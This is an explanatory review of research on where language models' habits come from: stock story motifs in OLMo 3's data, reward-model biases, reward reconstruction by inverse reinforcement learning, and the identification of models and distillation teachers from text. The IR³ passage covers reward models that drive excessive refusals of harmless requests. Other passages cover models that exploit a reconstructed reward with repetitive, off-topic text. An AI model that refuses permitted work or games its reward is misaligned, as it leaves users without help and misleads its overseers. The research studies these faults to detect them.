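Outsiders can search a model's training data only if the developer publishes it, as Ai2 did for OLMo 3. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used that data to look for the source of a familiar kind of story. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and OLMo's 7B Think model five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times each.

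Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". Just over half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The words are much rarer in every possible source. These are some of the rates per million words:

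| Word | Generated stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

A model that reproduced the mix of stories in its post-training data would use "Elias" about 53 times per million words. The four models together used it 46 times as often as that, and "lighthouse" about 300 times as often. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. Their frequency in the data can't account for a habit that appears in 88.3% of the output, so something must have amplified it.

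The amplification could have a fairly mundane cause, however. SFT teaches a model how to answer particular prompts, and most of the post-training stories came from real chatbot conversations, in which users often wanted fan fiction about games and cartoons. If only a few examples answered a bare request to write a story, and most of those were set in lighthouses, a model could learn the habit by imitation alone. Counting the words only in answers to such bare requests would test this. (The rates for generated stories also combine four models, while the training data belong only to OLMo 3.)

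Hamilton and Mimno found that the share of stories with at least one of the words rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts by stage add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the total of 3,053 that the researchers give.)

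This pattern suggests that preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened the habit, but the evidence comes from the training data rather than the model's outputs. Sampling stories from each published checkpoint would show when lighthouses became common in the outputs. The number of training stories about lighthouse keepers also fell at each stage, so most of them were in the SFT data.

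For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses equally often, DPO would have little direct effect on how often the model mentions them. A difference between preferred and rejected answers can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues found "not X, but Y" more often in preferred answers, but the counts were small (86 against 75 in Tülu 3's data and 253 against 200 in OLMo 2's). After they adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the construction.

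The mix of sources could also explain the rising share. At least one of the words appeared in 20.4% of the stories from a dataset of instructions with several constraints, but in only 2.6% of those derived from chatbot conversations. A stage with fewer stories from conversations would therefore have a higher share even if no one preferred stories with these words. Other models wrote much of OLMo 3's post-training data, and they may already have had the habit, in which case OLMo 3 would have learned to use "Elias" from their outputs.

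A word habit can grow in one training stage and shrink later. *The One-Word Census* reports that "serendipity" appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, yet it became the model's favourite word during SFT and then declined. A rise in the word's share of the later training data would have pointed to the wrong stage.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and towards the safest examples. This could explain why the models don't write fan fiction when asked for a story on any subject, but not why they choose a lighthouse over a bakery or a train station.

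### Biases in preference models

Stories with lighthouses and answers with goblins differ from other texts in many ways at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to isolate one feature at a time. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with users and validating their views) and vagueness (touching on many points without explaining any).

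For each feature, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared only the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

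The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Both groups strongly favoured lists, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time, so a preference for a superficial feature is not always a mistake. With flattery, the reward models were close to people, but the commercial judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. (The researchers themselves served as the human judges for vagueness, which makes that comparison less independent.)

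To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, and for lists the figure was 65.5%. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real expertise, and raters may be choosing the expertise. A reward model that learns to reward the jargon would then also favour it in an edited answer, where people dislike it.

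Edited pairs can also test whether reward models favour a particular phrase. Peng and colleagues changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in answers where the context didn't call for a correction. Three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons. A fourth favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore determine whether training encourages the phrase. But the researchers had no access to the rewards used to train the commercial models that overuse it.

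Bharadwaj and colleagues went on to retrain their reward models. They created between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature, in which a good answer beat a worse one that GPT-4o had rewritten to include the feature. These were the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
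| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The results for vagueness and jargon are good evidence that preference data can change what a reward model favours. They don't establish that the imbalance in the original data caused the bias, because counterexamples could correct a bias whatever its origin. A stronger test would balance the original data, train new reward models from the start, and include a control with the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much a language model's writing would have changed.

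### From correlation to cause

Reward scores on edited pairs can show that training pushed a model towards a word, and training data can show that the model had examples to learn from. But establishing that the push or the examples produced the habit requires retraining the language model.

Peng and colleagues outline how to trace the "not X, but Y" habit to its cause. Researchers would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and keep the prompts, data sources and number of updates fixed. They would change only the preference pairs that contain the construction, using closely matched edits, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The repeats matter because Suzuki and colleagues found that models trained on identical data can develop distinguishable habits when only the seed differs.

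The same design would work for Elias. Starting from OLMo 3's published SFT checkpoint, researchers could run DPO once with the original stories and once with varied names and settings in place of the recurring ones. If the lighthouses became equally common in both runs, those stories in the preference data could not be the cause, and the next experiment should edit the SFT data.

Only OpenAI can run the equivalent test for goblins. The test would need four versions of a model: one trained with both the Nerdy reward and the creature examples in the SFT data, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Comparing them would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the reused outputs, which OpenAI's combined fix can't do. For "delve", a company could train one model on its raters' original comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the suspect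 words replaced by plainer synonyms in both answers.

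## Reconstructing the reward from a model's behaviour

Most of these experiments need data or rewards that companies keep private. An investigator who has only the finished model and its reference model can instead infer a reward that would explain the change in behaviour.

### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

If training has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, solving the formula for that optimum for the reward gives

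$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is called the implicit reward. It is high for responses that the tuned model is much more likely to write than the reference model is. To calculate it, an investigator adds up the log-ratios of a response's tokens, which requires token probabilities from both models.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses:

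| Response | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

The log-ratios differ by 1.79, so at β = 0.1 the reward for response A must be 0.179 higher than the reward for B. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes only $Z$, so rewards of 5.179 and 5 would produce the same tuned probabilities as 0.179 and 0. The investigator can therefore recover only the difference between the two rewards.

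Rewards for different prompts therefore can't be compared. If the tuned model answers a prompt exactly as the reference model does, its responses might all have received a reward of 0, or they might all have received 10. Similarly, if a reward model gave the same bonus to every answer to a medical question, good or bad, the bonus would not affect the tuned model's behaviour.

The size of the inferred reward gap also depends on β. The same probabilities imply a gap of 0.018 at β = 0.01 and 1.79 at β = 1. Without knowing β, an investigator can rank the responses to a prompt and compare the relative sizes of the gaps, but can't put those gaps on the reward model's scale.

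### Inverse reinforcement learning on toxicity

An investigator who can only sample text can't calculate the log-ratio directly. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward from examples of behaviour by searching for one that would make that behaviour optimal. For language models, the examples are usually pairs of answers from before and after tuning, and the fitted reward has to score the tuned model's answer higher.

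In an early demonstration, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. Both models had already been through SFT. The researchers knew the true reward because it came from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a linear layer on top of a frozen language model to score non-toxic text above toxic text.

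The reconstructed rewards were tested on 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic. The reward recovered with the larger model classified 84.6% of the sentences correctly but agreed with the true reward on only 72.0%. A failed reconstruction that classified every sentence as non-toxic still agreed with the true reward on 64.2%.

The published percentages also imply that the true reward misclassified 83 sentences and that the recovered reward repeated only 10 of those mistakes, or 12%, which is slightly below its overall error rate of 15%. An auditor would care most about these mistakes, because they distinguish the reward that trained the model from a good measure of toxicity. However, some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off between toxic and non-toxic, because behaviour doesn't determine a reward's zero point.

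The training pairs contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, so the linear layer could have learned to detect toxicity even if RLHF had rewarded something else. The researchers did not test whether the method would find a fault planted in the reward.

Tuning the 70-million-parameter model again with the recovered reward lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. Reconstruction failed when the original RLHF had barely changed the model, because there was little difference in behaviour to learn from.

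### Contrastive reconstruction and known faults

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, developed a method that does not require toxicity labels. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the tuned model with four from the model before RLHF, and train a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer. If the network gives answer $y_i$ a score of $R(x,y_i)$, its probability of picking that answer is

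$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The best possible guess gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$. A perfectly trained network's scores would therefore equal the log-ratios, plus a constant for each prompt. The method needs only text from the two models and does not require calculating $Z$.

The researchers tested the method on five versions of Llama 2 7B, each tuned with a different known reward model. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When comparing two answers, the recovered and true rewards gave the higher score to the same answer 84% to 88% of the time.

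Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model with each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the first tuned models 46% to 49% of the time. This shows that the recovered rewards are useful, but models of similar quality need not have been trained on the same reward. In a comparison of methods, the retrained model achieved 94% of the original gain in true reward, yet about half of the initial KL divergence from the tuned model remained. DPO on the two models' answers came slightly closer without fitting a separate reward.

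To look for faults, the researchers split the recovered reward into contributions from many learned features and flagged those that contributed unusually heavily to answers already known to exploit the reward. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For one that encouraged excessive refusals, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

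The flagged features' total contribution ranked an exploiting answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time in three tests, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler measures. Penalising the features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

This is good evidence that the method can locate a fault someone has already noticed, but it has not been shown to find one that nobody suspects. Beigi and colleagues write that the method found the features without anyone specifying what to look for, but it needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of each fault.

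### Reward scores as a sign of preference training

If preference training pushes a model towards high reward, its text should score unusually high on reward models, perhaps even on ones its developer never used. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested this with an existing open reward model. A random GPT-4 story outscored a random human one 92.8% of the time (chance is 50%). The average across stories, news and biomedical text was 79.0%. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts correctly flagged only 16.7% of GPT-4's.

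Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further to prefer machine text to human text, using ChatGPT's answers and human writing that another model had partly rephrased. The average rose to 97.9%, and the share caught to 77.0%. But this training turns the reward model into a detector of chatbot text, so its success is weaker evidence about preference training. It also recognised text from a version of OLMo 7B that had been through SFT only, scoring 94% to 99%, so a high score can't establish that a model went through preference training. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because SFT examples already reflect human preferences.

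Later results show that the effect depends on the reward model. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of texts by four older chat models. In the main tests, the open reward model that Lee and colleagues started from ranked machine text above human text 70% to 73% of the time. Two other reward models did so 45% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

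The log-ratio worked better in some cases. Liu and colleagues calculated it from small Instruct models and their bases, without further training. In the same tests, it succeeded 97% to 98% of the time with Llama 3.2 1B, 85% to 88% with Gemma 2 2B and about 75% with Qwen2.5 1.5B. None of these models had written the texts. The Llama result suggests that different companies' post-training shifts models in partly similar directions, although the weaker Qwen results show that this is not equally visible in every pair of base and Instruct models.

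However, these log-ratios leave out the prompt, whereas post-training rewards answers to particular prompts. They also add up over tokens, so the best cut-off depends on the length of the text. They can be good detectors without matching any reward a developer used.

### Missing references and unfinished training

The log-ratio requires the right reference model, which most companies don't release. If an investigator substitutes another base model, differences between the two models' pretraining will look like rewards. A phrase that the substitute writes half as often as the real reference gains 0.69 in log-ratio, even if training never rewarded it.

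The choice matters in open lineages too. Between a base model and its final version, the log-ratios of the stages add up:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}.$$

Liu and colleagues use this property to justify comparing an Instruct model directly with its base. But the first term on the right comes from imitation. If later stages used different values of β, the total also weights their rewards unequally.

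Training also normally stops before the optimum. In the two-response example, suppose the developer had stopped when the probability of A reached 0.75. The odds of A would have doubled instead of rising sixfold, and the investigator would infer a reward gap of 0.069 instead of 0.179. If every gap shrank by the same factor, their relative sizes would stay the same. But training can also open a gap between equally rewarded answers, as it did with the numbers 1 and 2 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment. A log-ratio would then suggest that the reward strongly favoured the number the model kept producing, although both numbers earned the same reward.

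A similar problem arises when a habit spreads beyond the prompts where training rewarded it. If the goblin habit did spread from the Nerdy personality to ordinary chats, a reconstruction would show a reward for goblins in chats where OpenAI never applied one.

### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Limited data leave further ambiguity, because many rewards can separate the same set of answers. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text. This variety is a problem for an auditor, because only one reward trained the model, though the researchers see it as a strength because it offers several interpretations of what people prefer.

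A reconstructed reward can classify better without being more accurate. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) recovered a toxicity reward with Pythia 410M, giving extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward got wrong or barely separated. They measured the recovered reward's distance from the true reward after removing differences in level and scale, where 0 is a perfect match.

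| Method | Classification score (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy method | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on errors identified from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on pairs with small or wrong margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Of the three reconstructions, the one that classified best was the furthest from the true reward. An outside investigator could calculate the classification score but not the distance, and might therefore choose the worst reconstruction.

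One response is to estimate a range of plausible rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards and narrowed it in five rounds, each with new data. Retraining a model on the inferred reward can expose a bad reconstruction. A model trained on the average reward from the first round exploited it by producing repetitive, off-topic and cut-off text. Training on the averages from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

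A narrow range can still be wrong, because the method only covers rewards that are linear in a fixed set of text features. It also worked less well for helpfulness, where the recovered reward was higher for the tuned model's answer in only about 73% of pairs.

### A reward recovered from imitation

A model trained purely by imitation also has an implicit reward. Tan and colleagues point out that the formula can give an aligned model a "secret" reward even if its developers never used an explicit one. For any two models that can produce the same responses, the log-ratio is a reward that makes the second model optimal relative to the first, so finding a reward that fits is not evidence that the developers used one.

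Suppose a base model uses lists in 10% of its answers, and the SFT examples use them in 30%. A model that imitates the examples perfectly has 3.9 times the base model's odds of writing a list. At β = 0.1, this looks the same as the effect of a reward of 0.135 for lists, although nobody scored any answers.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derive rewards from examples. They had GPT-5.1 write answers for adults and for children, then trained a simple classifier for each audience to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from another model's. The classifiers used eight features, including length, topic and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children.

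The classifier's score could then serve as a reward. SFT on the examples gave Qwen2.5-3B a 79.0% win rate against its original version, and further training on the score raised this to 85.8%. Although the score separated two models' answers well, it was a poor guide to quality among answers from a single model. An AI judge preferred the highest-scoring of 16 such answers to a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar.

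### What to call a reconstructed reward

A reconstructed reward summarises how behaviour shifted between two models on the prompts an investigator tried. The investigator can treat it as a record of the training objective only with separate evidence that the developer used a reward with a KL penalty, that the reference model is the right one, and that training came close to the optimum. Even then, it shows only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and the absolute size of those differences is unknown without β.

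Beigi and colleagues knew the objective and the reference model because they ran the training themselves. An outsider studying a commercial model usually knows neither. Published checkpoints help, but they are not always enough. Ai2 has released the models from before and after OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage, but that stage has no KL penalty, so there is no β to convert the log-ratios into rewards.

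## Identifying a model and its teacher from text

An outsider who cannot reconstruct a developer's reward may still be able to identify which model wrote a text, or whose outputs a developer used to train a model. Researchers use similar methods for both questions.

Distillation passes some of a teacher model's habits to its students, and those habits can help an investigator identify a model's teacher. But they can make it harder to tell which model wrote a text, because text that resembles GPT-4o's writing could come from GPT-4o or from any model trained on its answers.

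### Telling models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

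They ran the same test on four open post-trained models of seven to nine billion parameters and on their base versions. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for the post-trained models and 87.3% for the base models, so the base models were again distinctive. The nine-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the post-trained models answered chat requests while the base models continued text from web pages.

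To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| Text given to the classifier | Commercial models | Open post-trained models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Markdown marks only, words replaced | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
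| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

(Random guessing would give 20% in the first column and 25% in the others.)

Formatting alone was enough to identify the post-trained models most of the time, but it helped little with the base models, which mostly wrote plain text. The results on shuffled texts show that much of the identifying information is in word choice, such as frequent use of "certainly". Paraphrasing and translation replace most of those words, yet accuracy stayed above 90% for the post-trained models, so the classifier must also have used the content of each model's answers. These figures are probably too optimistic for real cases, because an investigator would not normally have thousands of examples rewritten in the same way as the suspicious text.

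Models from the same company are harder to tell apart. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance would give 25%. In *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the 13-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA had similar fingerprints. A detector trained to separate one model's text from human writing easily recognised text from other models in the same family but performed poorly on text from unrelated models.

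All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of candidates, so they misattribute any text whose true author is missing from it. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's responses, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An investigator who had left Grok off the list would have seen a consistent answer and no sign that it was wrong.

### Closely related models

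Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues tested how similar two models can be before their texts become indistinguishable (*Every Model Leaves a Trace*, October 2026). They collected answers to 799 prompts from 19 models in eight families and measured layout, grammar, word and character sequences, and embeddings.

With one model from each family, a classifier using all of these features was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This is lower than Sun and colleagues' result partly because there were more candidates and because the classifier was trained on only about 640 responses per model. Stripping the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced accuracy to 67.0%. Paraphrasing the whole response before stripping it reduced accuracy to 55.9%. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was 22–27%.

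The task mattered at least as much. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the source model for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of rewritten passages and 39.4% of texts that combined supplied notes. A draft polished by a model is therefore much weaker evidence of which model was used than an essay written by one.

The researchers also tested pairs of related models, where guessing would be right half the time:

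| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two sizes | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Two sizes | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Two sizes | 79.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 and 3.2 | Two releases | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

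The students were at least as easy to tell from their teachers as many sibling models were from each other. A company accused of distillation therefore can't clear itself by showing that its model's writing differs from the alleged teacher's.

The most fine-grained comparison used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small update to a model's weights. Modarres and colleagues trained these updates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, then added each update at eight strengths, from zero to full. The classifier, which used word and character sequences, separated the adapted versions from the original 60.2% of the time for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. It separated versions at neighbouring strengths 51.5% of the time for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen, so neighbouring versions of Llama were practically indistinguishable.

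### Different fingerprints from the same recipe

If two models write distinguishably, it's tempting to conclude that their developers trained them differently. But the small models that Suzuki and colleagues trained were distinguishable even when they differed only in their random seed, which sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. The researchers also varied other ingredients one at a time, with three models in each test:

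| What differed | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (the size of each training update) | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 39.9% |

Changing the seed made the models about as easy to tell apart as changing the learning rate did, and easier than changing the weight decay did. The accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether two models were trained with different recipes or with the same recipe and different seeds.

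The same thing happened in post-training. The researchers fine-tuned one base model three times on the same instruction data, changing only the order of the examples. The classifier identified the right version 40.3% of the time.

These accuracies look low because they are for single texts, but an investigator with access to a model can collect many. Suppose a classifier is right 46% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two models. If its errors are independent, its most frequent answer over 100 texts would be correct about 97% of the time. With enough text, an investigator can tell almost any two models apart, even two training runs of the same recipe.

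When Suzuki and colleagues extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or initial weights became steadily harder to tell apart. These differences may therefore matter less in commercial models, which train on much more text, although different companies never train on identical data.

### Habits inherited from a teacher

Distillation can both erase and create differences between models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is chance. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on responses from Llama and one on responses from Gemma. A classifier told these copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

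The experiment shows that SFT on a model's outputs passes on its style. It is much harder to infer a teacher from a shared style, because the resemblance doesn't show which model learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 off the candidate list, the classifier attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's responses to Microsoft's Phi-4. When they left off ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic text, so Phi-4 may be the one that learned from others. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third.

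In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's outputs can reveal which of five candidate models was its teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of the candidates: two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following instructions.

Two obvious methods for identifying a student's teacher failed. One measured how similar the student's texts were to each teacher's, in words or in meaning, and did about as well as chance. The other assumed that a student's text would be especially predictable to its own teacher, but summaries by Gemma's student were much less predictable to Gemma than summaries by other teachers' students.

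Sentence structure worked better for identifying the teacher. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so "the new policy reduces" and "a recent study found" both become determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns across the teachers, recorded which ones appeared in each text, and trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from them. On the students' texts, the classifier was right between 51% and 71% of the time on seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing.

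A classifier using sequences of one to four words was right between 44% and 68% of the time. The patterns therefore had a clear advantage on some tasks, such as 69% against 56% on commonsense questions, but a small one on others, and on general instructions the word sequences were slightly ahead. (The paper's text and its table give different accuracies for three datasets, though they agree on which method won each.)

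Even the better method often picks the wrong teacher for a text, and it can only choose from a list of candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that fine-tuning the model further, training on several teachers, or using teachers with similar training data could obscure the signal. A company making a commercial model is likely to do at least one of these.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

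An investigator gets much stronger evidence by measuring how a model has changed. In July 2026, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, proposed a test that needs text from each candidate teacher, and token probabilities from both the suspected student $S$ and an earlier checkpoint $R$ from the same lineage. If teacher $k$ answers prompt $x_i$ with $y_i^{(k)}$, its score is

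$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)-\ell_S\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)\right],$$

where ℓ is a model's average negative log-probability per token. This is the log-ratio from reward reconstruction, averaged over tokens and applied to other models' writing. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose the student's loss ℓ is 1.2 on teacher A's text and 0.8 on teacher B's. The loss on B's text may be lower only because that text is easier to predict. If the earlier checkpoint's losses were 1.5 and 0.9, subtracting the student's losses gives scores of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so training moved the student further towards A.

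The researchers tested this on 19 small students they had trained on mathematics answers from one of three teachers, and included a fourth model among the candidates as a decoy. The test identified the right teacher for every student. Without the earlier checkpoint, the student's likelihood alone never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher.

In one run, researchers saved a student based on Qwen2.5-1.5B after every 16 training examples. The true teacher already ranked first after 32 examples, whichever of the three it was. The first 16 examples had left the weights unchanged, so a single effective update was enough to identify the teacher. The setting was unusually favourable because the researchers had the exact starting model and knew that it had not been changed in any other way.

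The method also worked on seven public models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs by DeepSeek or others. R1 came first among ten candidates every time. But the researchers identified several conditions under which the test fails:

- **Missing reasoning.** When they used only R1's final answers, without its written-out reasoning, the test identified R1 for none of the models. Many commercial models hide their full reasoning.
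- **Unusual prompts.** When the teacher had answered under a highly specialised prompt, the test was right for two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own writing to the prompt raised this to three.
- **A poor reference.** For students based on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using the base model as the reference instead of the Instruct version lowered accuracy from 100% to zero when GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher.

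It is harder to tell whether the developer used any of the candidates at all. To decide, the investigator checks whether the margin between the two highest scores exceeds a threshold set on known cases. This was right 82.9% of the time for new students of familiar teachers, but only 60.5% of the time for teachers absent from the known cases, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the researchers removed one of these unfamiliar teachers from the candidate list, the full test, which also requires two sets of prompts to agree, wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

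Rawat and colleagues then applied the test to models whose training is in dispute. When they tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version as the reference, R1 ranked highest among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. R1 came out between the preview and QwQ-32B, which is consistent with it being the teacher.

For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, was much older and smaller, so almost anything R1 had learned since then could have contributed to this ranking, including ordinary math training.

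A second test pointed to o1 as well. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters particularly often, and a model trained on their outputs should find those characters less surprising. The researchers measured how much its score worsened when they replaced the characters with plain codes. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1, and 0.937 for R1. A gap nearly 13 times as large as in any confirmed student is puzzling, and may say more about the distant reference than about distillation. The researchers themselves call these results preliminary. (One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

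### Comparing outputs when the weights are public

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method that doesn't need an earlier checkpoint, but researchers have tested it only on image models. The investigator must have the student's weights and be able to query each candidate teacher, but doesn't need any of the training data.

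For image classifiers, the investigator first uses the weights to train a generator of artificial images that the student classifies confidently. The student and every candidate then classify those images. One version of the score is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\delta\big(g(x_n),f_k(x_n)\big)+\epsilon},$$

where $g$ is the student, $f_k$ is the candidate, δ is the KL divergence between their predictions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The highest score wins. Another version compares the whole set of predictions at once. For models that turn text into images, the researchers gave each model an empty prompt and compared the resulting pictures.

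The candidate lists were short, with four architectures in one test of image classifiers and three in another. Shi and colleagues report higher accuracy than the strongest earlier methods in all their settings, by 20.0% for text-to-image models and by more for classifiers. But some candidate always scores highest, even if none was the teacher, so deciding whether a candidate was the teacher again requires a threshold set from known cases.

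The method would need changes to work on language models. Its image generator relies on statistics stored in a kind of layer that language models generally lack, and its score requires the teacher's full predictions, which commercial language models rarely reveal.

### Distillation disputes

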